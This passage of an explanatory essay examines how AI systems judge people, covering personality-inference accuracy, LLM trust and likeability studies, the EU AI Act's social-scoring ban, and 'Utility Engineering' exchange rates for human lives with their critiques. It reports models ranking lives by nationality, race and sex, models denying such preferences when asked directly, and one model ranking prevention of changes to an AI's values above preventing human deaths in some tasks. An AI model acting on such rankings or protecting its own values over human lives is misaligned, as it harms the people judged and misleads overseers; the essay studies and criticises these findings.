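A correlation describes a whole sample, so it doesn't directly tell the manager how likely a judgement about the nurse is to be wrong. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the probability that the model places a person in the correct half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The formula comes from geometry. Picture the two scores as two arrows from the centre of a circle, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The scores put a person on opposite sides of the average only if she falls in one of the two wedges that this angle creates, and those wedges make up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The rest of the circle is the probability that the scores agree.

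This table adds some less forgiving measures. It shows what happens to the tenth of people whom the model rates highest on a trait.

| Correlation | Correct half, all people | Of those rated in the top tenth, share truly there | Of those rated in the top tenth, share truly below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 27% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 39% | 10% |

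With about the accuracy that Wright and colleagues reached, the model puts 37 people in 100 in the wrong half, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Almost a quarter of those it rates as exceptionally conscientious are less conscientious than average. Both figures are based on people's own questionnaire answers, so errors about what people are really like could be more or less common.

A weak correlation can still be valuable to someone who makes many decisions. If ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with a trait, an employer who hires the top-rated tenth of applicants gets a group that averages 0.7 standard deviations above all applicants on that trait. The employer benefits even though many individual judgements are wrong and some applicants lose a job because of those errors.

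Rare faults are even harder to identify. Suppose 100 of 10,000 nurses steal drugs, and a model flags 80% of the thieves and only 10% of the others. That is much more accurate than a correlation of 0.4 allows. The model would still flag 990 honest nurses along with 80 thieves, so about 93% of the nurses it flagged would be innocent.

### How models decide whom to trust

Lenders and employers often care less about a person's traits than about how far they can rely on her. Lerman and Dover (2026), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulated decisions with five LLMs in five scenarios and compared the models with about 1,000 people. They used a standard division of trustworthiness into competence, integrity and benevolence. A borrower might run her business well, keep her promises and care about the people she deals with, or do only one or two of these.

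The models' decisions broadly resembled people's. In most scenarios, a person's competence, integrity and benevolence strongly predicted how much the models trusted them. But age, religion and gender also affected some decisions, especially those about money. With about 1,700 decisions for each combination of model and scenario, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so a statistically significant bias may make little difference to an applicant.

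The models also relied on different factors, and in some cases neither trustworthiness nor demographic details predicted their decisions well. A loan applicant's chances could therefore depend on which model the bank bought, for reasons that neither she nor the bank would know.

Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* describes AI models' judgement as more rigid and less nuanced than people's, with biases that may be harder to detect. One advantage of this rigidity is that an auditor can submit the same loan application thousands of times with only the applicant's religion changed, which is impossible with a human loan officer. It is less certain that anyone will run such a test.

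The experiment shows which details affect the models' trust, but not whether the models trust the right people, because everyone in these scenarios was imaginary and there are no loan repayments to check.

### How models decide whom they would like

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (August 2026), Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues had 34 LLMs rate 12 invented students from 1 to 7 on how likeable they seemed as potential friends, a judgement with no correct answer. The researchers designed four students to be socially attractive, four to be unattractive and four to be mixed, using ten characteristics such as warmth, willingness to give as well as take, and a sense of entitlement.

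The average ratings were 6.16 for the attractive students, 4.70 for the mixed ones and 2.93 for the unattractive ones. Every model put the three groups in this order. The models' rankings of the 12 students had an average pairwise correlation of 0.95, although some models gave higher ratings overall than others. When 198 people rated six of the profiles, rewritten to describe employees, their ranking was similar. But the models rated attractive profiles more positively than people did, and unattractive ones more negatively.

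This exaggeration wouldn't matter to someone who needed only a ranking, but a company that used a model's scores to reject everyone below a fixed cutoff might turn away a difficult applicant whom most people would tolerate.

Changing the names and pronouns made almost no difference. Across 14 models, the average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the versions with the gender swapped. GPT-4, by contrast, exaggerated how agreeable women are. Newer models may be less biased, or they may have had less need to infer warmth from gender because the profiles described behavior, such as how someone treats her friends.

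Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the study's profiles from the researchers' specifications, and the researchers then revised them to express the intended traits. This limits what the study shows about judging real people, because data such as a nurse's emails and shift records contain no such description of her. The models agreed almost perfectly when given a clear account of someone's character, but this doesn't show that they could infer character from those kinds of records.

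### Group statistics and beliefs about a person

More accurate models would not answer every objection to judging a person's character from data. Some philosophers argue that a belief about a person can wrong her even if it is based on accurate probabilities.

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers a waiter who expects a Black diner to leave a small tip because of statistics about how Black diners tip on average. Even if the statistics are accurate and the diner does leave a small tip, Basu thinks the diner has a complaint against the waiter for the belief itself, not only for any bad service that results. The waiter has treated him as something to predict from his race, much as a person who takes Strawson's objective attitude sees someone as a thing to manage.

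Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), puts more weight on the risk of mistakes. She distinguishes thinking that something is probable from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and no longer looking out for signs of error. The historian John Hope Franklin was once hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She may have been right that most of the Black men in the building worked there. But her mistake harmed Franklin, and such mistakes harm the same people repeatedly because many others rely on the same generalisation. If a thousand employers use one model, or several models that agree, they could all make the same mistake about the same applicant.

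Courts face a similar problem, which legal scholars call the proof paradox. In an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 pay. The organiser sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet almost everyone thinks the organiser should lose. If he could win this way, he could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people would feel differently if a witness with fairly good eyesight testified to seeing the man climb the fence, even though witnesses are often wrong.

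Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the man had paid. The witness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence, but the attendance figures would have been the same. A manager can ask a similar question about an AI system's judgement of the night nurse. If the system calls her dishonest because drugs often go missing from hospitals like hers, it would do so even if she had never taken anything. If it relies on drug counts from her own shifts, its answer would have been different if she had behaved differently.

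Evidentialists reply that only evidence determines what someone should believe. On their view, the moral harm a belief does is a reason to act carefully, but it can't make the belief any less likely to be true. Ignoring accurate statistics also leads to mistakes. A doctor who refused to consider that heart disease is more common in older patients would miss some cases. Tamar Gendler argued in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) that in a society structured by race, people may have to choose between ignoring some information about base rates and accepting the distortions that come with using it.

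Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), defended evidentialism but argued that many beliefs like the waiter's are unjustified by ordinary standards of evidence. A statistic about a group may justify thinking that something is likely true of a particular member without justifying the belief that it is true. This seems a strong reply where the probabilities are modest. If a score puts 37 people in 100 in the wrong half, we can object to calling the nurse careless because of it without appealing to a moral principle. It is less clear what Gardiner's argument implies if a future model is right 99% of the time on group statistics alone, which is the kind of case that Basu and Bolinger would still worry about.

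The distinction between individual and statistical evidence is also less sharp than the rodeo example suggests. When a model infers from the nurse's diary that she is conscientious, it still places her in a group, people who write like her, and relies on how they tend to behave. But she chose the words, and a different person might have written something else. An auditor could test a system by changing the nurse's recorded conduct while keeping her age, race and workplace the same, then doing the reverse. If only the second change affects the score, the system is judging her by her age, race or workplace.

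A developer could reduce the problem by having the system report a probability, such as "There is a 63% chance that she is more conscientious than average", instead of a verdict. A busy manager may still read this as "she is conscientious". Even a correct judgement of her character would not settle whether the respect owed to her depends on her character at all.

### The EU ban on social scoring

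European Union law restricts some uses of these judgements whether or not they are accurate. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time in certain circumstances. The evaluation must rely on their social behaviour or on personal or personality characteristics, including characteristics that the system has only inferred or predicted. The resulting score must also lead to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

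- Treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated. For example, a hospital might score its nurses' honesty from a year of their posts on a parenting forum and refuse promotion to those with low scores.
- Treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A hospital that used a score to dismiss a nurse for a few late arrivals might fall under this heading, even if all the data came from work.

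The ban covers both selling and using such systems, and it applies to companies as well as public authorities. It also protects groups, so a landlord could not avoid it by scoring neighbourhoods instead of individual tenants.

The Act's ban does not cover all inference of personality from text. It would not apply to Wright and colleagues' study, because nobody was treated worse because of a low score. Most credit checks that use relevant financial data would also fall outside it, since the Act's preamble exempts lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. AI systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness mostly fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which require precautions such as human oversight. The difficult cases will depend on what counts as an unrelated context or a disproportionate penalty, and the article leaves a lot of room for argument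 about both.

Article 5(1)(d) comes closer to the philosophers' objection. It bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An investigator could therefore use AI to help examine drug counts from the night nurse's own shifts, but not to predict from her personality score alone that she will steal.

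## How language models rank lives and describe humanity

The EU's ban applies to companies that set out to score people, but language models can rank people without anyone intending it. If researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose which of two groups to save, its choices form a ranking. They can then calculate an exchange rate, which is the number of lives in one group that the model's choices treat as equal to one life in another. In 2025, researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

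Researchers can check whether a model still ranks the worth of lives in the same order when they ask in a different way, but no survey could show whether that ranking is right.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, calculated the exchange rates in four steps.

1. Make the model choose. Each question describes two outcomes, for example that 100 people from Japan survive a terminal illness or that 500 people from the United States do, and asks which state of the world the model would prefer. It has to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

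2. Give each outcome a utility, a number that shows how strongly the choices favour it. A model may choose an outcome once and reject it the next time, so the method treats each utility as varying around a mean, following a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)). Here μ is an outcome's mean utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. A program looks for the means and variances that best fit all the choices.

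3. Fit a curve to each group. The curve is U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The utility of saving one life is b, and a shows how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The researchers left out any group whose utilities did not fit such a curve well.

4. Find the quantities at which two groups' curves have the same utility. If ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, the exchange rate is ten to one.

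Of the 11 countries compared, Nigeria came first and the United States last, with Pakistan above China and China above Japan. In a similar comparison of religions, GPT-4o's choices treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

### How a small gap becomes a large ratio

Suppose two groups' curves have the same slope, a, but one has a higher b. The utilities are equal when a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂, so

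N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

The calculation divides the gap between the groups by *a* and then takes the exponential, so a modest gap can produce a huge ratio when the curve is flat. The table shows this for a gap of 0.7, assuming that every outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5.

| Slope (a) | Chooses ten lives over one in the same group | Chooses the favoured group when numbers are equal | Exchange rate |
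|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 76% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 76% | 16 to 1 |

Both models favour one group over the other equally often, but the second has a much higher exchange rate because the number of lives affects its choices so little. It would save one person instead of ten in 28% of cases, which may be more alarming than the exchange rate, so a headline that it "values one group 16 times as much" would be misleading.

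A flat curve also magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the gap changes the exchange rate by about 11% if a is 1, but by about 49% if a is 0.25.

When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. Suppose b is the same for both groups, but a is 0.25 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Ten lives in the second group then equal about 16 in the first, a ratio of 1.6, while 1,000 lives equal about 4,000, a ratio of 4.

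### Coherence and scale

These objections apply to the size of the ratios. Mazeika and colleagues also made the broader claim that LLMs have real systems of values, which become more coherent as models grow. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth.

One test of coherence is whether a model's preferences form cycles. If it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of utilities can represent its preferences. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options, the new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones.

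This is good evidence that large models' answers to such questions are far from random, but weaker evidence for the exchange rates. Models will rank a kayak well above an asteroid strike under nearly any wording, and large differences like these can keep the overall correlation high even if the utility of saving people from one country moves by 0.7. As the table shows, a shift of that size can produce a ratio of 16 to 1.

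### Allowing the model to say "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had no neutral answer to choose. They had it compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. A four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each pair, produced an unequal ranking much like the one in the original study. When a five-point scale added "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

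An appendix to *Utility Engineering* gives a reason to doubt that the ranking came from the question, as this result seems to show. When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option comes first, which looks like a way of expressing indifference. It always takes the money when the sum rises to $10,000, and always takes the car when the sum falls to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, so if GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, the method would have given lives in those countries equal utilities. Something else must have made it favour some countries.

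Both results can be true of the same model. A manager might sincerely say that she has no preference between two equally qualified nurses, yet pick the younger one whenever she has to choose. Which result matters more depends on how the model is used. If a hospital asks an AI system for its policy on nationality, the system can say that all lives count equally, but it may have to pick one patient when two need the same bed. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how large the forced preference was.

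### Rewording the question

Another critic reran the original experiment with the researchers' released code and argued that the question was ambiguous. It asks the model to choose between, say, 600 Christians being saved and 500 Muslims being saved, without stating what happens to the other group. A model could treat this as a question about which piece of news is preferable. The critic therefore rewrote the options to state both outcomes: either 600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die, or 500 Muslims live and 600 Christians die.

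The new wording brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. The critic found that GPT-4o's choices treated 6.2 American lives as equal to one Japanese life with the original wording, but only 1.7 with the new one. For Christian and atheist lives, the ratio fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the countries didn't change, with Nigeria still above Japan and Japan above the United States.

The study's lead author replied that the team meant the model to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied. If deaths are added to the options, the options then describe different states, so he would not expect the utilities to be exactly the same. He accepted that the models do not have a single utility function.

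The critic answered that news about a life tells you more than whether that person lived. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. It could then be quite reasonable to prefer hearing that they have saved a Nigerian. The lead author pointed out that the study asked about terminal illness, which exists everywhere. This is a fair reply to the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why spelling out the consequences shrank the ratios so much. If the original question was about news, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is a misleading way to report the answer, because most readers will imagine someone deciding who dies.

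### Reasoning before answering

The original questions required a one-letter answer, so the model could not reason before answering. In the same discussion, the lead author said the team had new results in which letting the model reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's fast and slow thinking.

Reasoning does not necessarily eliminate the problem, although some readers concluded that it does. A ratio "closer to 1" may still reflect unequal valuations, and reasoning does not always improve a judgement. In the life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, it moved GPT-5.4's valuation of a longer life further from people's.

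Khan and colleagues tested whether asking LLMs to reason first changes their hiring preferences. Five LLMs rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. An employer could therefore have got a different shortlist from the same letters just by asking for reasons first.

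Neither a model's immediate answers nor its answers after reasoning are automatically its real view. If a hospital uses a system that answers immediately because the decision is urgent, the immediate answers are the ones that affect patients. But a ranking based on one-letter answers is a poor guide to how a system that always reasons first will behave.

### Estimates by race and sex

A blogger later applied a similar method to newer models and reported large differences in how they valued lives by race. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, saving a white person counted for about an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 weighted most racial groups almost equally but gave white people about a twentieth as much weight as the others. Grok 4 Fast weighted everyone almost equally.

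The differences by sex were smaller, but models generally favoured saving women over men. A man's life counted for about two-thirds of a woman's in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, and for less than a quarter in GPT-5 Mini's.

The objections to the GPT-4o figures apply here too. The ratio alone does not show whether a preference is moderate or near-absolute. A ratio of 20 to 1 could come from a gap of 3 between the two groups' curves if a is 1, or a gap of 0.75 if a is 0.25. With the variances assumed earlier, the model would favour one group more than 99% of the time in the first case and 77% of the time in the second.

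The results for GPT-4o can't show how these newer models would respond if they were given a neutral option, told who would die, or allowed to reason. A newer model's ranking might persist under conditions where GPT-4o's disappeared, so each model needs to be tested separately.

The blogger accidentally tested the effect of wording by including both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which are largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the first phrase top among the immigration-related groups and the second next to bottom. This is hard to explain as a judgement about those people's worth. The model was probably responding to the attitudes that usually accompany each phrase in its training data.

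The same could be true of racial labels. Wang and colleagues suggested that people who call someone "white" in writing often belong to another group, so the label may reflect outsiders' attitudes. Researchers could test this by describing the same people in other ways, such as by name or family history. The effect could still do harm even if the labels fully explain it, because hospital records and application forms contain labels too.

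### Changing the task

Most people who use LLMs give them a task instead of asking which lives they prefer. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes the ranking. They asked models to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason for several hundred words before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

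One experiment used 50 outcomes, including gaining or owing money, preventing a death in one of seven parts of the world, and nuclear war. The broad ranking hardly changed with the task, and the rankings from two different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96.

The finer details were much less stable, and about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. Rankings of human lives were among the least stable, while those of world events such as nuclear war were among the most stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing one death below preventing changes to an AI's values for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog and for none in the other tasks.

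To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest ratio across the five settings by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, so if the smallest ratio for a pair was two, the largest would typically be about five.

This figure is not directly comparable with the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, because it is based on utilities rather than numbers of lives. It also uses the two most extreme of five settings, and between two typical settings the ratio changed by a factor of only 1.55. Some of the largest shifts may be partly arithmetical, because dividing by a utility close to zero exaggerates small changes. Comparing lives with a gain of $1 million or $100 million should have avoided most of that problem, but the rate between money and a human life still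 varied by a factor of about 1.9.

The models were free to reason, so these results also suggest that reasoning does not give a model one fixed set of exchange rates. A single-letter version of the experiment showed broadly the same patterns.

### Ranking countries

The same study re-examined an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had put 20.3 million comparisons of places to GPT-4o-mini. Some of their 311 questions were about measurable facts and others were about taste. They concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, meaning richer and mostly Western countries, and that this bias is built into generative AI. Their results seemed robust because the model gave consistent answers 97% of the time when they repeated a question with the options reversed.

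Trhlik and colleagues reduced the audit to 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or more beautiful people, and two were more factual, about democracy and life expectancy. They asked each question in the same five settings as before and found that the models' choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between pairs of settings. To see how much of this could be noise, they paraphrased the questions for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and separately varied how randomly it chose its words. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in only 10% of comparisons, and varying the randomness produced them in 5%.

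Changing the task affected the rankings most on questions of taste, but it also affected them on factual questions. A country's life expectancy is the same whether someone is writing a school essay or a Reddit post, so if a model ranks France above Japan for the essay and below it for the post, one of those rankings must be wrong. Questions of taste have no correct ranking to check the answers against.

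Every model also leaned more towards the Global North than its own overall average when it had no task, and more towards the Global South when writing a video blog. The original audit gave GPT-4o-mini no task, so it may have measured that model near the northern end of its range. On the subjective questions, the French, Chinese and Claude models leaned towards the Global South overall. The new study didn't retest GPT-4o-mini, so the audit may still be right about that model. But its conclusion about generative AI in general looks too strong.

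Without a task, the models' reasoning was formal and full of hedging, much like a school essay, so leaving out the task did not give a neutral measurement. An auditor who asks questions this way learns how a model responds when it has no task, which may be the least common way people use it.

### Asking models for a controversial take

How models are questioned also matters when they describe people in general. In an informal test by the company ModelCompare in October 2026, most models described people as preferring belonging over truth. The test was not a controlled study, and reports differ on how many models it included, so the size of the majority is unclear.

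Experimenters could test this claim about what people value by measuring how often people repeat a false statement to stay on good terms with a group, and how that changes when being wrong has more serious consequences. Agreement among models is much weaker evidence, because the models learned from overlapping text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suggested shared training data as the cause.

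The prompt also asked for a "controversial take", which rules out most of what a model might otherwise have said. Suppose a model asked just to describe people would give 100 different answers, only three of them controversial, and two of those three say that people prefer belonging to truth. That idea would make up 2% of all the answers but 67% of the controversial ones. Most models could therefore give the same controversial answer even if the idea plays a very small part in how they usually describe people.

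A better test would be to ask the same models for an uncontroversial description, a flattering one and the one best supported by evidence, and also for an argument that people prefer truth to belonging. If they produced that argument just as readily, ModelCompare's result would mainly show that the models can supply a provocative opinion on request.

### When an answer counts as a judgement

All these experiments measure how a model answers when asked in a particular way. People's answers also depend on how they are asked, and we still say that people have opinions, so it would be unfair to deny that a model has a judgement just because its answers vary.

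It is reasonable to treat an answer as the model's judgement if it stays the same under changes that should not matter and helps to predict what the model does elsewhere. The broadest rankings meet the first condition fairly well. Saving lives generally ranks above receiving money, and nuclear war ranks near the bottom, whatever the model is writing. It seems fair to call these rankings the model's judgements, at least in the sense that they are stable features of how it answers. The order of countries in GPT-4o's choices is less certain, because it held after the rewording but disappeared when the model could choose "No preference". The ratio of ten to one did not hold under either change.

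There is less evidence about what models do when they aren't giving one-letter answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the model's utilities. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities also predict some open-ended answers. But a model can probably tell that such questions are hypothetical, and its answers may not match what it would do in a real emergency.

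A critic of the study suggested more realistic tests. Researchers could ask a model to advise on a military conflict, compare charities that work in different countries, or run a simulated company whose factories sometimes kill workers. They could change only the nationality of the people at risk. If GPT-4o accepted ten times as many expected deaths among American workers as among Japanese ones, the exchange rate would describe how it acts. Without such evidence, a hospital should not assume that a model would apply this rate to its patients, or that a model that answers "No preference" would treat them equally.

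## Whether a person's worth can be inferred from facts

Suppose a hospital's AI system proves from drug counts that a night nurse has been stealing morphine. A year later, she and another patient need the same bed, and the system puts her second because of the theft. Its record of her may be entirely accurate, but that doesn't show that she ought to come second.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with what is the case and then, without any explanation, start making claims about what ought to be. The system's reasoning has the same fault. Written out in full, it would be:

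1. The nurse stole morphine.
2. Anyone who steals morphine is worth less than someone who doesn't.
3. So the nurse is worth less than the other patient, who has never stolen any.

Drug counts, camera footage and a confession could all support the first statement. None of them supports the second, which is the missing premise.

A language model can't establish from its training text alone that thieves are worth less. If most writers treat them that way, this is evidence only of what those writers value. To conclude anything about the nurse's worth, the model would also need the premise that most writers are right.

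Some philosophers think facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that if someone says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that he ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only for people who already accept the rules of promising. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't let the hospital's system infer a nurse's worth from facts about her. A nurse who steals loses her licence under the rules of her profession, but no accepted rule reduces the value of her life.

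Value naturalists, as Street (2006) describes them in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, hold that facts about value are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If they are right, some natural fact about the nurse might be her worth. But someone would have to show which fact that is before a system could look it up, just as chemists had to discover what water is.

The facts don't establish that people are equal, either. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer as saying that equality does not depend on intelligence, strength or moral capacity, and that the principle is "a prescription of how we should treat humans". So a manager who insists that the nurse's life counts as much as anyone's also needs a moral premise and has to argue for it.

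### Two kinds of respect

Most people believe that everyone deserves equal respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall argued that these beliefs are compatible because they concern different kinds of respect. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for her character or for how well she does something. Recognition respect means giving a fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. When the respect is for a person, that fact is simply that she is a person.

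Evidence bears directly on appraisal respect. The theft is a good reason to think less of the nurse's honesty, but that reason disappears if the drug counts turn out to be wrong because of a clerical error. Appraisal also depends on the premise that honesty is a merit, which hardly anyone disputes. Accuracy is the harder problem, because personality scores are often wrong about individuals.

We owe the nurse recognition respect solely because she is a person, so evidence about her conduct, whether of the theft or of years of heroic work, can't change how much we owe her. We don't need an AI system to establish that she is a person.

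Her conduct can still change how the hospital should treat her. Recognition respect requires the manager to take her interests seriously, but it does not require him or her to ignore the theft. Keeping her away from the drug cupboard responds to the risk she poses. Putting her second for a bed because of the theft, which has nothing to do with her medical need, treats her interests as less important than other people's.

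In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci prefers to distinguish hierarchical respect from egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical idea is more fundamental and that the egalitarian idea came mainly from the Enlightenment, particularly from Immanuel Kant. If he is right, the historical texts from which a model learns about respect will include many by writers who thought a duke deserved more of it than a servant, but the number of such writers would not show that they were right.

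### Utilitarian and perfectionist accounts

Utilitarians judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce. They give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, but one person may have more at stake than another. Suppose the nurse would live another 40 healthy years with treatment and the other patient would live five. If neither would survive without the bed, a simple utilitarian calculation favours giving it to her, because she would gain eight times as many years. For a utilitarian, her theft matters only for its consequences, such as the risk that she will steal again and leave patients in pain.

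On this view, data about age, health and likely behaviour help to decide whom to save, and a system that predicts them well could be useful. But the ratio of eight to one compares how much good each rescue would do. It doesn't mean that the nurse is worth eight times as much as the other patient, since a utilitarian would give equal weight to an hour of equally bad pain in either of them.

Perfectionists think a good life consists of developing human capacities, such as knowledge, creativity and moral character. Many care equally about everyone's development. On a more elitist version, which some readers find in Friedrich Nietzsche, the finest people count for more. Evidence of talent or virtue would then be evidence of worth, and Darwall's distinction would largely disappear.

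Both theories add a moral premise that is not in the data. A system that ranks patients by the years they have left or by what they have achieved relies on such a premise, even if its developer never chose one.

### The case for a distant judge

Lack of contact might be an advantage in judging how much people should count. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we should weigh our own interests against someone else's "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either of us. An AI system that knows a nurse only through data seems to fit this description, because it has never envied her, covered a shift she missed or owed her a favour.

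But Smith's impartial spectator develops through a great deal of contact with other people. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* explains that people first learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who approve or disapprove of them. They then realise that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something to gain. Because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a well-informed and impartial onlooker, drawing on their experience of judging others and being judged.

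Ben-Moshe suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. At first, it applies its own society's standards impartially. In a slave-owning society, it might give equal weight to the interests of all free people but not count those of slaves. At the second stage, it considers everyone an action affects, so it can condemn slavery itself. A model trained on a society's writing could easily remain at the first stage. Its training data may also include abolitionist writing, but learning to predict text does not by itself give it a reason to favour the abolitionists' views.

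Roderick Firth proposed a much more demanding judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He argued that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A system without contact meets some of his conditions much better than others:

- Omniscience about non-moral facts. The system fails, because the record omits most of what happens to people. More data would help, but no record would be complete.
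- Omnipercipience, the ability to imagine all those facts vividly. The system may have read thousands of descriptions of pain. Whether it can imagine pain, or only produce the words of someone who can, is an open question.
- Disinterestedness, which means having no special interest in particular people or things. The system has no family or salary to protect. But its training may have given it a bias in favour of some groups, or of its developer.
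- Dispassionateness, which means having no emotions towards particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. The system probably does better than a human here, though it can reproduce the effects of other people's hatred.
- Consistency. Current models fail this condition, since their rankings of human lives depend on the task, as Trhlik and colleagues found.
- Normality in all other respects. Firth's observer is otherwise an ordinary human being, which an AI system plainly isn't.

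Nobody else meets all these conditions. Firth thought that any plausible account of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we can't tell how such a being would react, or why its reactions should bind us. This objection is a good reason to prefer Smith's more human judge, but that judge depends on the kind of experience the system lacks.

### The human prejudice

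In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argued that human worth cannot be assessed from outside, because there is no cosmic point of view from which people could be important or unimportant. He thought that people who conclude from the size of the universe that human life is insignificant mistake the absence of a test of cosmic importance for failing one. Human beings matter to us, and he saw nothing surprising or mistaken in that.

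Critics call this attitude speciesism, by analogy with racism. They argue that we should value people for characteristics such as self-awareness and rationality, and should check whether each individual has them. Williams replied that if we hear human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are. He also asked why self-awareness should count and being human should not. Critics might answer that we value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. If they say instead that self-awareness is simply better, they rely on the cosmic point of view again.

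He was especially critical of utilitarians who appeal to an ideal observer. He thought that if such an observer really took on all the world's suffering, the experience would be an unbearable nightmare, and anyone guided by it would want to destroy the planet.

Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both answered this argument, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes and disputes their replies. They pointed out that most utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering, so an ideal observer would want to destroy the world only if suffering outweighed happiness. Grau answers that the happiness would be little consolation to anyone who felt all that suffering. That may be true, but it shows only that such a person would be in no state to judge. People can weigh pain fairly without feeling it, as a surgeon can with two patients.

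Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary basis for concern, because we probably wouldn't care if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau replies that "human being" is an everyday moral concept and not a genetic one, and that we would count the silicon people as human. He adds that many of our customs show concern for humanity as such. We don't eat our dead, for example, although they are neither rational nor self-aware.

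Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams, and calls Savulescu's attack the most thorough. One of Savulescu's points survives these defences. He says that pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, there could also be one to care about humanity. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether such reasons exist, and Williams's case depends largely on there being none.

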